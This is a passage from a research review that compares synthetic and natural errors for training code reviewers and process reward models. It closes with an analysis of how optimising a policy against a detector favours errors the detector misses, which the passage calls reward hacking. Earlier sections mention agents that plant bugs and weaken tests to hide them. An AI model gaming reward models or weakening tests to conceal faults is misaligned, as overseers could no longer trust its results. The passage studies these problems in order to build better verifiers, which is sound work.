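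*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer that can search a whole repository and run programs. In deployment, the team gave up some recall for greater precision so that programmers would keep using the reviewer. They accept more false alarms from the reward models used in training, where the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible.

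Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on problems that people had confirmed in OpenAI's own code. It caught a larger share of the problems in human-written code than of those in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so the reviewer may miss the same kinds of problems that Codex introduces, but the problems in Codex's code may also be harder to find. The test includes only known problems, so it can't show how many others the reviewer misses.

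### Possible reasons for the different outcomes

Part of the contrast between the two projects may come from their different measures. The ETH Zurich team counted how many real bugs a classifier caught, while OpenAI asked which of two critiques was better. Under OpenAI's measure, CriticGPT could miss many bugs and still beat a human reviewer who missed more.

OpenAI's planted bugs were also subtler than ETH Zurich's. OpenAI's contractors tried to fool a critic, while the ETH Zurich injector chose its changes at random. OpenAI did not train a second critic on easy bugs, so we can't tell from its results how much the subtlety mattered.

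In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) found evidence that training on obvious errors prepares a verifier poorly for subtle ones, even when both kinds come from the same models. They trained verifiers to pick the one correct program out of two to five attempts by relatively weak models, so all the errors were natural. The wrong programs in training passed at most half of their tests. The best verifier chose correctly 88% of the time on new problems of the same kind and 84% of the time when stronger models wrote the programs, but only 67% of the time when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests.

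The code around the bugs is a less likely explanation, because both projects trained and tested on bugs in the same kind of code. OpenAI's contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers, and the critic was tested on ChatGPT's natural errors. The ETH Zurich team injected bugs into human-written code and tested on human bugs. Neither project compared matched with unmatched code.

CriticGPT started with much more knowledge. Even without special training, ChatGPT found many more planted bugs than the human reviewers did, which means that much of CriticGPT's skill came from earlier training. The ETH Zurich experiments also suggest that pretraining helps. After the same two training phases, CuBERT caught 13.7% of real variable misuses, while a graph neural network without pretraining on code caught 1.2%, at slightly lower precision. The two models also differ in design, so pretraining may not account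 for the whole gap.

OpenAI also used a different kind of feedback. The ETH Zurich classifier learned from labels on functions, so any feature that gave away a damaged copy could help it. CriticGPT's reward came from comparisons between critiques of the same damaged answer, so a critique had to identify the bug to win, and showing that someone had tampered with the code was not enough. Signs of tampering could still help CriticGPT locate the bug.

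McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to isolating the value of planted bugs. When they trained critics only on critiques of unaltered answers, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs in an automatic evaluation by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the reward model caused the drop. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an unaltered answer was better, but they agreed more when they knew of a specific bug that a good critique should mention. If the researchers are right, planted bugs helped by making human judgments more reliable, even though the bugs did not closely resemble ChatGPT's own mistakes.

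### Natural bugs are harder for untrained detectors too

As with image captions, natural errors in code can be harder to find than injected ones, even for models that were only prompted. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve such models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. Forty-two designs each had a correct version, a version with a real mistake made by a language model, and a version with one injected change. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the injected bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%).

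Mahmud suggests that an injected change often stands out, while a model's mistake is in code that the model generated to look right. But the reviewers' recall was high on both kinds of bug, and they wrongly rejected about 22% of the correct designs. The mistakes in the full benchmark came mostly from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model family, and a stronger policy might make less obvious mistakes.

Even labels from tests need checking. In the original benchmark of 120 designs, six "buggy" versions worked correctly and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss.

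Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured how far training on synthetic errors carries over to natural ones. They trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to repair software and to write a test for each repair. The test acts as the error detector, rejecting any repair that fails it. To reward good tests, the team made wrong versions of each repair, called mutants, using fixed rules for some and a stronger language model for others. Tests that rejected more mutants earned more reward.

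The rewarded set also included wrong repairs from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The tests therefore learned partly from on-policy errors, and the experiment doesn't show what synthetic errors can achieve alone. The table gives the percentage of wrong repairs that the tests rejected:

| Source of the wrong repairs | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
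|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation rules from training | 72 | 80 | 91 |
| New mutation rules | 64 | 73 | 84 |
| Mutants by a different model | 58 | 68 | 79 |
| Natural errors by other models | 51 | 62 | 74 |

After reinforcement learning, the tests' rejection rate was 17 points lower for natural errors than for familiar mutants. The gap was already 21 points for the original model's tests, so natural errors were harder to catch even before this training. Reinforcement learning raised the rejection rate by 11 or 12 points for errors from every source, including natural ones. These figures suggest that training helped as much with natural errors as with mutants, but the rejection rate on familiar mutants would still overstate the rate on natural errors.

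The size of the gap is uncertain. Elsewhere, Mohsin and colleagues report a rejection rate of 87% for natural wrong repairs by several models, without explaining why this is so much higher than 74%. The tests also rejected about a fifth of correct repairs.

A more varied injector improved results on new mutants and real repairs. When the team used only mutants made by fixed rules, the tests rejected every mutant for all of the training problems but caught only 66% of new mutants. When the team added mutants from the stronger language model, the tests rejected every mutant for 88% of the training problems and caught 85% of new mutants. Of the real repairs that the tests accepted, 42% were correct, up from 35% with rule-made mutants alone.

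Using the trained model's tests instead of the original model's to choose among the original model's repairs also raised the share of problems solved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

### Bugs that coding agents make by accident

Several recent projects use coding agents, which can edit files and run programs, to inject bugs into whole repositories. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent adds a bug and weakens the existing tests to hide it, and a solver agent must then repair the code. Each bug must change a minimum number of files, which rules out the simplest edits. *SWE-Hub* (2026) accepts an injected bug only if a test that used to pass now fails. A failing test is good evidence that the code is broken, but it doesn't show that anyone would have made that mistake.

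The bugs that agents inject vary widely in realism. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of bugs injected into machine learning programs from 1 to 5. Bugs rated 1 are open sabotage with made-up comments to justify it, while those rated 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes, such as using the positions from a sort as if they were ranks. A developer could use such ratings to filter training data, although a particular policy may never make some of the bugs that look honest.

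In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones in the same collection of software projects. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 either to introduce a subtle bug or to add a new feature without breaking anything, and in the second case they kept the result if an existing test failed. The accidental bugs are natural errors, but they would be on-policy only for a policy trained from that same model.

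Most of the deliberate bugs either left stored information out of date or changed data that two parts of the program shared. The prompt had suggested shared data and hidden changes of state, which may explain much of this pattern. The accidental bugs covered a wider range of types, in proportions closer to those in human-written code.

The accidental bugs were much less like typical human ones in size. The changes that introduced them affected 4.2 files and added 416 lines on average, because each change contained an entire new feature. The averages for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, were 1.2 files and 6 lines. The accidental bugs were also harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones and 71% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

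Sonwane and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on successful repairs. After training on existing collections of bugs, it solved 49.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Further training on repairs of accidental bugs raised this to 51.9%, while the same amount of training on deliberate bugs left it at 49.9%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the same training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on them raised it to 42.2%.

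These differences are small, and they concern models that repair bugs. Those models are given code that is known to be broken and a description of what goes wrong, whereas a reward model has to detect whether there is a bug. The advantage of accidental bugs could therefore be larger or smaller for a reward model.

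## Injected and real mistakes in step-by-step reasoning

The most controlled comparison of injected and natural errors in reasoning tested small language models on finding mistakes like the ones they make themselves. Other studies tested process reward models, usually on solutions written by another model.

### Teaching small models to notice mistakes

Wu and colleagues borrowed their method from self-driving cars. A driving system that learns only from perfect driving gets no examples of returning to the middle of the lane. Engineers therefore randomly shift the camera's position in the training data and train the system to steer back. Wu and colleagues asked whether injected mistakes could similarly teach language models to correct themselves, without the expense of reinforcement learning.

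The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, one copy of each model learned only from correct solutions, and another learned from a mixture in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% had one to four errors injected at random steps.

To inject an error, Wu and colleagues' program replaces a correct step with three new ones. In the solution to 1234 × 5678, for example, it changes the sum of 9872 and 86380 from 96252 to 106252, then adds the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum. Language models normally learn to predict every word of a training example, which would have taught the model to make the mistake as well. Wu and colleagues prevented this by masking the wrong step, or leaving it out of the loss, so the model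 could read the wrong sum but was not trained to write it.

The injected errors were based on real ones. For multiplication, six rules were written after a review of the mistakes made by two models trained on correct solutions. The rules included changing one digit, changing two neighbouring digits, and adding or omitting a carry. How often each rule applied was then adjusted to maximise the number of final answers that a separate model, Gemma 2 2B, got right. Half of the injected Sudoku errors were illegal moves. The other half broke a convention of the correct solutions, in which every move fills a cell that has only one possible number left.

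Wu and colleagues also checked how well the multiplication errors matched the models' own. For each model, they collected 100 solutions in which the copy trained on correct solutions had miscalculated, and sampled 10,000 injected errors for the step where each solution first went wrong. The model's exact error was among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma. In 70% of Qwen's cases, more than 15% of the injected errors were identical to Qwen's.

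In the main test, they cut solutions off just after the first error and had the model trained on injected errors continue. The model counted as recognising the error if its next step flagged a mistake, and as correcting it if the step after that was right. The injected errors came from the same program used in training, and the natural ones came from the copy of the model trained on correct solutions.

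Qwen recognised 94% of the injected errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma's recognition rate fell from 83% for injected errors to 20% for natural ones. Qwen's fell only from 100% to 78%, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, Qwen repeated the original mistake.

Training on injected errors therefore did little to improve the models' final answers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

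### Why covering the errors did not suffice

The figures of 95% to 99% overstate how closely injected errors match natural ones, because Wu and colleagues measured the match only at steps where the model had already gone wrong. During training, the program chose steps at random, and a good model would have got most of them right.

The copy of Qwen trained on correct solutions got 92% of the multiplications right, and each solution has seven steps. If every wrong solution contains one wrong step, Qwen goes wrong at roughly 1.1% of steps. Only about one in ninety injected errors would then fall on a step that Qwen would have gotten wrong, and some of those would differ from the mistake Qwen would have made.

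But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Llama got only 2% of the multiplications right, so at least one step in seven went wrong in nearly every problem, and at least 14% of the injected errors fell on such steps. Llama still did more than 40 points worse on natural errors than on injected ones.

A more basic problem is that a model makes errors where it gives the wrong step a high probability. Suppose a model learns to flag any step it would have given a probability below 10%. On an easy addition, it gives the correct sum 99%, so any injected wrong sum gets at most 1% and is flagged. On a harder addition, it might give 60% to a sum with a missing carry and 35% to the correct one. If it then writes the wrong sum, the rule does not flag it.

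This rule would do very well on injected errors without checking the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, and Qwen must have learned something better for multiplication, since it detected 78% of the natural errors. But the explanation does fit Qwen's tendency to repeat a mistake it had just identified, because it still assigned the wrong step the highest probability.

The difficulty of checking the work doesn't seem to explain the result. Checking an addition is about as hard as doing it, so a model that can't add reliably can't reliably catch a wrong sum. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku partly to test whether this was the cause, because checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding one. Qwen's recognition fell even further on Sudoku.

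The Sudoku evidence also has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues did not measure how well the injected errors covered the natural ones, so the fall from 94% to 8% may partly reflect the wrong mix of injected errors. They also counted a move as wrong if the cell had more than one possible number left, even when the move broke no rule of Sudoku, so some of the errors that Qwen accepted may have been legal moves.

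The results are also hard to apply directly to reward models. Both tasks are toys, the models are tiny by current standards, and the main test counted the errors a model recognised but not how often it announced a mistake after a correct step. Most importantly, each model judged errors made by a close copy of itself. A separate reward model might make different mistakes and be less likely to accept the policy's. This advantage would shrink if the two models started from the same pretrained model, as OpenAI's code reviewer and Codex did.

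### An earlier result with natural errors

A model can fail to correct its own mistakes even after training on natural errors. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Google's Gemini models two attempts at each problem. The model could correct its first answer on the second attempt, but it was not told whether the first was right.

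In one experiment, a model was trained on pairs of its own wrong and right answers to turn the wrong answer into the right one. As training continued, it got better at correcting first attempts by its original version but worse at correcting the first attempts it now made itself.

The same thing happened with code. After training on such pairs, Gemini repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it had to correct its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second. Before this training, accuracy had risen by 3 points between attempts. After reinforcement learning on its own attempts, with an added reward for turning wrong answers into right ones, it rose by 12.2 points.

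These results concern correction, which requires more than detection. Models trained on pairs often left their first attempt almost unchanged, so they may have learned not to edit rather than failed to notice the error. Still, Kumar and colleagues showed that even natural errors can become out of date when the policy changes. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap on simpler tasks, where they could measure how many natural errors their injected ones covered.

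### Two tests for process reward models

Two benchmarks for process reward models differ in where their errors come from. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts with correct solutions from PRM800K, a public collection of model-written solutions to MATH problems with human labels for the steps. GPT-4o then edited these solutions to introduce eight kinds of flaw, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and circular reasoning. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a detector accepts different routes to the same answer.

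PRMBench has 6,216 cases. Volunteers checked a tenth of them and found that over 92% of the edits were correct and reasonable. The score combines performance on correct and wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8, while the best of the 25 models scored 68.8.

Some of the flaws PRMBench tests for, such as redundant steps, are not mistakes in the usual sense. A reward model that ignores them could still be good at catching mathematical errors.

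*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses natural errors. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Up to five annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged the whole solution correct. If no three annotators agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% this way, probably including some of the hardest cases, so ProcessBench may make natural errors look easier to find than they are.

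ProcessBench calls its score $F_1$, but calculates it differently from the $F_1$ of earlier sections. Let $a$ be the share of wrong solutions in which the detector finds the exact first error, and $b$ the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A detector that accepts every solution finds no errors, so it has $a=0$ and scores zero. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, accepted 82% of the correct solutions to MATH problems but found the first error in only 18% of the wrong ones, so it scores 29.5%.

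Natural errors do not always lead to a wrong final answer. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the school arithmetic solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. A reward model that learns only to recognise wrong final answers would miss these errors.

### Whether models rank alike on both

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, list scores on both benchmarks for many detectors. Combined with the original results, their figures make it possible to check whether a detector that does well on edited steps also does well on natural solutions. The table gives seven examples, with scores out of 100:

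| Detector | PRMBench | ProcessBench | ProcessBench, MATH problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 | 29.5 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 53.6 |
| GenPRM-7B | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.9 |
| o1-mini, only prompted | 68.8 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| GPRM-4B, first stage of training | 72.9 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

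Scores are not comparable between the two benchmarks, but rankings are. In these three papers, eleven trained reward models, excluding the GPRM models, have scores on both benchmarks. The Spearman correlation between their two rankings is 0.80, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. It rises to 0.88 when ProcessBench is limited to its MATH problems, which most closely match the problems in PRMBench. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of the problems and not from the difference between edited and natural errors.

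Choosing a reward model by its PRMBench score can still mean picking the one that does worse on natural solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B beats the model trained on PRM800K by 7 points on edited steps but is 14 points worse on natural solutions. Part of that 14-point gap may come from Skywork-PRM-7B's threshold for rejecting a step, which Zheng and colleagues set using the school arithmetic problems.

Most of the eleven models learned from natural solutions, so their rankings are weak evidence about models trained on synthetic errors. GPRM-4B is a better test because the first stage of its training used solutions with injected errors. A stronger model analysed each step, and GPRM-4B learned to write similar analyses before giving a verdict. It also considers the steps after the one it is judging.

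After this first stage, GPRM-4B scored 5.5 points higher than GenPRM-7B on PRMBench but 2 points lower on ProcessBench. Training on injected errors may have given it an advantage on PRMBench's edited steps that did not carry over to the natural errors in ProcessBench. But its ProcessBench score of 72.3 is high for a small model, so a model trained on injected errors can still detect natural ones well. The stronger model's analyses and the ability to read later steps may account for much of that score.

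Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on difficult examples from PRM800K, whose errors are natural. The score rose by 1 point on PRMBench and by 2 points on ProcessBench. Training on natural errors would be expected to help more on ProcessBench, whose errors are also natural, but the difference is too small to prove much.

Many reward models miss both injected and real errors. On PRMBench, RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepted 95% of the correct steps but flagged only 13% of the wrong ones. On ProcessBench, it found the first error in 21% of the wrong solutions to MATH problems. GPT-4o was more balanced on PRMBench, accepting 83% of the correct steps and flagging 58% of the wrong ones.

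Song and colleagues also used seven reward models for best-of-8 selection and found almost no correlation between the results and the models' PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but was second best at choosing solutions with the right answer. The seven models' selection results were within 2.4 points of one another, so their order could be due to chance. Even so, a reward model can be useful for choosing answers but poor at finding wrong steps.

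### Errors with recalculated consequences

Changing one step of a solution can make it inconsistent with the next. In the solution to 1234 × 5678, the second addition is 96252 + 740400 = 836652. If an injector drops the carry, the result becomes 736652. If the next line still starts with 836652, a detector can find the error by comparing the two lines, without doing arithmetic. Reward models that mainly score a solution for consistency, like those Xu and colleagues studied, would easily catch such errors.

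*StructReward* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images and text, uses a strong model to introduce an error into exactly one step of a correct solution by the current policy. According to the paper, natural wrong solutions are hard to label because they may contain several interacting errors. Changing only one step makes the location of the error clear, but risks later steps contradicting the new one.

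The alternative is to recalculate everything after the error. In the multiplication, the last line would become 736652 + 6170000 = 6906652, which is correct given the wrong number before it. Then the only way to find the error is to check the addition where it happened. Natural mistakes often look like this, because a model that has written a wrong number usually continues from it.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) automates error injection for logical reasoning. A program builds a chain of deductions from a set of rules and verifies each step with a symbolic prover, which tests whether one statement follows from others. The program then chooses a step and introduces an error suited to the rule used there, such as changing the conclusion or applying the rule backwards. The prover recalculates the later steps as if the wrong conclusion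 were true.

For most types of error, the program next checks whether the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. If it does, the step is not an error, so the program discards the example, which removes one source of wrong labels. For errors in the structure of the argument, such as a reversed rule, the program checks the structure itself, because the conclusion may happen to be true. Finally, the program translates both the correct and the wrong chain into ordinary language, using the same names and background.

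Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B on these chains and tested it on ProcessBench. Its $F_1$ rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The improvement is evidence of transfer, since the model learned from synthetic errors in logic and the test contains natural errors in mathematics. But the final score is low, and with 5,000 examples the score on one of the two olympiad-level sets fell from 5.3 to 4.1.

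The method also produces only a narrow range of errors, because each has to fit one of the program's templates. It works best for problems that a symbolic prover can represent. If a policy misreads a question or chooses an unhelpful strategy, its mistake may not fit any template.

### Comparison with labelled natural solutions

Models trained on labelled natural solutions get much higher scores on ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K and reached 56.5. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, needed only a fifth of PRM800K to reach 58.3 with a newer model. These figures make the synthetic logic data look very weak, but the models had different starting points:

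| Starting model | Training data | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 synthetic logic examples | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural mathematics solutions, automatic labels | 26.6 and 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | None, only prompted | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | PRM800K, human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% of PRM800K, human labels | 58.3 |
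| Qwen3-4B | Natural solutions, labels for the outcome only | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Both of the above | 65.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the models based on Llama-3.1-8B. The two in the third row, the RLHFlow reward models, were trained on natural solutions with labels estimated from repeated attempts to finish them. They score 7 to 9 points higher than Chi and Wang's model, a much smaller gap than the 37 points between Chi and Wang's model and the one trained on PRM800K. Even this gap may come from the subject of the training data, because the RLHFlow models learned from mathematics and Chi and Wang's from logic.

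Results on logic problems support that explanation. Chi and Wang had Llama-3.1-8B write eight solutions to each problem and used several reward models to choose one. Their own reward model averaged 0.591 over seven benchmarks, compared with 0.528 for the untrained Llama. Two other Llama models, apparently the RLHFlow ones, scored 0.575 and 0.557. Training on synthetic errors therefore helped the reward model judge a policy's natural solutions in a similar subject, and helped slightly more than training on natural errors from mathematics.

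Results were similar for Qwen-based reward models. The one trained on synthetic chains scored 0.615 and the best alternative scored 0.610, a difference too small to show that either kind of data is better.

A reward model trained on real mistakes can still perform poorly if those mistakes are badly labeled. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared human labels with labels estimated by finishing a solution many times. Models trained on the estimated labels were much worse at locating wrong steps than one trained on the human-labeled PRM800K dataset, even though they had more data. This is partly because the estimation method gives a wrong step a good label when the solution still reaches the right answer.

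The result with outcome labels weakens the case for synthetic errors in mathematics. Gan and colleagues reached 56.2 using natural solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall. A developer can easily get such labels for problems with known answers, after filtering out solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Adding labelled steps raised the score to 65.8. Synthetic errors have a clearer advantage where the final result is hard to check, but their transfer to natural errors is also hardest to measure there.

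### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a reward model, one on synthetic step errors and the other on the same number of natural ones, with equally reliable labels, and then test both on the same natural solutions. No published study seems to have done exactly this, but *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) came close.

They divided mistakes in mathematical reasoning into six types, including calculation errors, contradictions of earlier steps and invented facts. They gave Llama-3-70B instructions and two explained examples, and had it first check whether a correct step suited a given type of error, then write a wrong version. Wu and colleagues had also tried to generate errors with language models, but the errors were often implausible or came with an admission that they were errors.

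Li and colleagues produced 12,000 examples with injected errors for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and another 12,000 for MATH. They also took 12,000 examples from Math-Shepherd's training data, which consists of natural solutions with estimated labels. There was therefore twice as much synthetic data as natural data if they combined the two synthetic sets, and an equal amount otherwise.

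To test the reward models, they generated 64 solutions to each problem with Llama-3-70B and let each reward model choose one. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen answer was right. All the reward models in it started from LongFormer, a small language model:

| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no reward model | 88 | 48 |
| One reward model, human-labelled solutions | 89 | 53 |
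| One reward model, Math-Shepherd's natural solutions | 91 | 54 |
| One reward model, injected errors | 89 | 54 |
| Six reward models, injected errors | 94 | 57 |

With a single reward model, training on injected errors worked about as well as training on Math-Shepherd's natural errors or on human-labelled solutions. Each benchmark had only 700 human-labelled solutions before error injection multiplied them. These results are the best evidence so far that synthetic step errors can replace natural ones when a developer uses a reward model to choose among a policy's answers.

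The comparison does not separate the source of the errors from the quality of their labels. The injected errors had fairly reliable labels, while the Math-Shepherd labels were estimates of a kind that, in later work, made reward models worse at finding wrong steps. If natural errors are better training data but have worse labels, the two effects could cancel out and give the same result.

The measure is also a weak test of error detection. To choose correctly from 64 answers, a reward model only has to rank a right answer first, which it can do without finding the wrong step in any of the others. Song and colleagues' results with best-of-8 selection show that choosing right answers and finding wrong steps may have little in common.

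The best result came from adding the scores of six reward models, each trained on one type of injected error. Li and colleagues did not train six models on different types of natural error, so the gain of 3 points over Math-Shepherd could come from the injected errors, the more detailed labels or the use of six models instead of one.

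## How optimisation changes which errors remain

The comparisons so far mostly tested detectors on fixed sets of outputs. Training a policy on a detector's scores can lower the detector's recall on the policy's errors, even though the detector is unchanged and would do just as well on its original test set.

### An example of selection

Suppose 50% of a policy's outputs are correct, 40% contain errors like the corruptions in the detector's training data, and 10% contain errors unlike them. The detector accepts 95% of the correct outputs, 5% of the familiar errors and 80% of the unfamiliar ones. Because familiar errors are four times as common, its recall on all errors is 80%.

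A developer now keeps only the accepted outputs and trains the policy to produce the three groups in the same proportions. Out of 1,000 outputs, the detector accepts 475 correct ones, 20 familiar errors and 80 unfamiliar ones. Four fifths of the remaining errors are now of the kind that the detector usually misses. The table shows what happens if the developer repeats this with fresh outputs from each new policy:

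| Rounds of selection | Correct | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar errors | Recall on the policy's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 80% |
| 1 | 82.6% | 3.5% | 13.9% | 35% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 21% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 20% |

The policy gets much better, so the detector is useful. But after two rounds of optimisation, the detector catches only about a fifth of the policy's errors, while a test on fresh synthetic errors would still show 95% recall.

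The same thing happens with any mixture of errors. Let $a$ be the chance that the detector accepts a particular wrong output, and $\bar a$ its average over the policy's errors, so that recall is $1-\bar a$. After one round of selection, the average becomes

$$\bar a' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a]} = \bar a + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\bar a}.$$

In the example, the miss rate after selection is 0.20 + 0.09/0.20 = 0.65, so recall is 35%. A variance is never negative, so selection can't raise recall, and it leaves recall unchanged only if all errors are equally easy to catch. A detector that does very well on errors like those in its training data and badly on others has a high variance, so its recall falls quickly.

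Recall levels off at 20% in the example because the policy learns only the proportions of the three groups. A real policy might also learn which unfamiliar errors the reward model misses, and recall would then fall further.

Selection is also riskier on hard problems, even if the detector's recall stays the same. Suppose the detector accepts every correct answer and misses 5% of wrong ones. If a policy solves half of its attempts at a problem, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If it solves only 5% of its attempts, 49% are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in mathematics. It grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before a verifier had accepted one answer and rejected another. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight.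 Two language models that judged the same answers put the last figure at 24% and 13%, so they seem to have missed many of these errors too.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, describe a similar process in systems where a cheap model answers questions and a verifier sends doubtful answers to an expensive model. A developer can train the cheap model on the expensive model's corrections, but errors the verifier accepts never get corrected. They argue that the error rate will therefore level off near the initial error rate multiplied by the share of errors the verifier misses. With the numbers above, that is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The rate could fall further if training on the caught errors also fixed some of the missed ones. This floor remains theoretical for real language models, because this kind of training made their small models worse.

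### When missed errors overtake correct answers

In the example, selection eventually removes the unfamiliar errors because the detector accepts them less often than correct outputs. Suppose instead that it accepts 99% of them and still accepts 95% of correct outputs. The table shows the new result:

| Rounds of selection | Correct outputs | Outputs that the detector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 59.4% |
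| 1 | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 95.5% |
| 39 | 50.0% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 98.7% |

At the start, there is one unfamiliar error for every five correct outputs. Each round multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the two groups are equal after

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln(0.99/0.95)}\approx 39$$

rounds. The share of correct outputs rises for two rounds and then falls, but the acceptance rate keeps rising. This is reward hacking, and a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement.

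If the detector accepts one kind of error as often as it accepts correct answers, selection can't change the ratio between them. The crude column check for addition in the first section accepts every correct sum and every dropped carry. If a policy starts with three correct sums for every dropped carry, its accuracy can't rise above 75%, even if selection removes all its other errors.

A wrong answer can score higher than a correct one if the reward model responds to something other than correctness. The linear reward model discussed earlier subtracted 1 point for an error and 2 points for each unit of a feature that the injector had left behind. A correct answer whose clumsy wording happens to produce one unit of that feature would lose 2 points, while a fluent answer with a natural error would lose only 1. Such a reward model could rank every synthetic pair correctly and still reward the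 policy for writing fluent errors.

### The effect of a penalty

For the training objective in the first section, with reward $r$ and penalty weight $\lambda$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call this exponential tilting. For a wrong answer $y_w$ and a correct answer $y_c$ to the same prompt, it gives

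$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_c)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

If the wrong answer scores 1 point higher and $\lambda$ is 0.5, optimisation multiplies its frequency relative to the correct answer by about 7. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. With a weak penalty, an error that the starting policy almost never makes can therefore become more common than the correct answer.

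Repeated selection is a special case of this formula. After $k$ rounds, selection has multiplied an output's probability by $a^k = \exp(k\ln a)$, where $a$ is the output's acceptance rate. This matches the formula with $\ln a$ as the reward and $\lambda = 1/k$, so weakening the penalty has the same effect as adding rounds.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether toward correct answers or toward errors that the reward model misses. Under the formula, an output with zero initial probability stays at zero, so the policy can't learn to exploit an error that the initial policy never makes. Real training only approximates the ideal policy that the formula describes.

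### Random errors and learnable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes between random and systematic mistakes by a detector. The chance of a random mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. A systematic mistake depends on some other property of the output, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to exploit only systematic mistakes, because it can learn to produce the property that triggers them but can't control chance.

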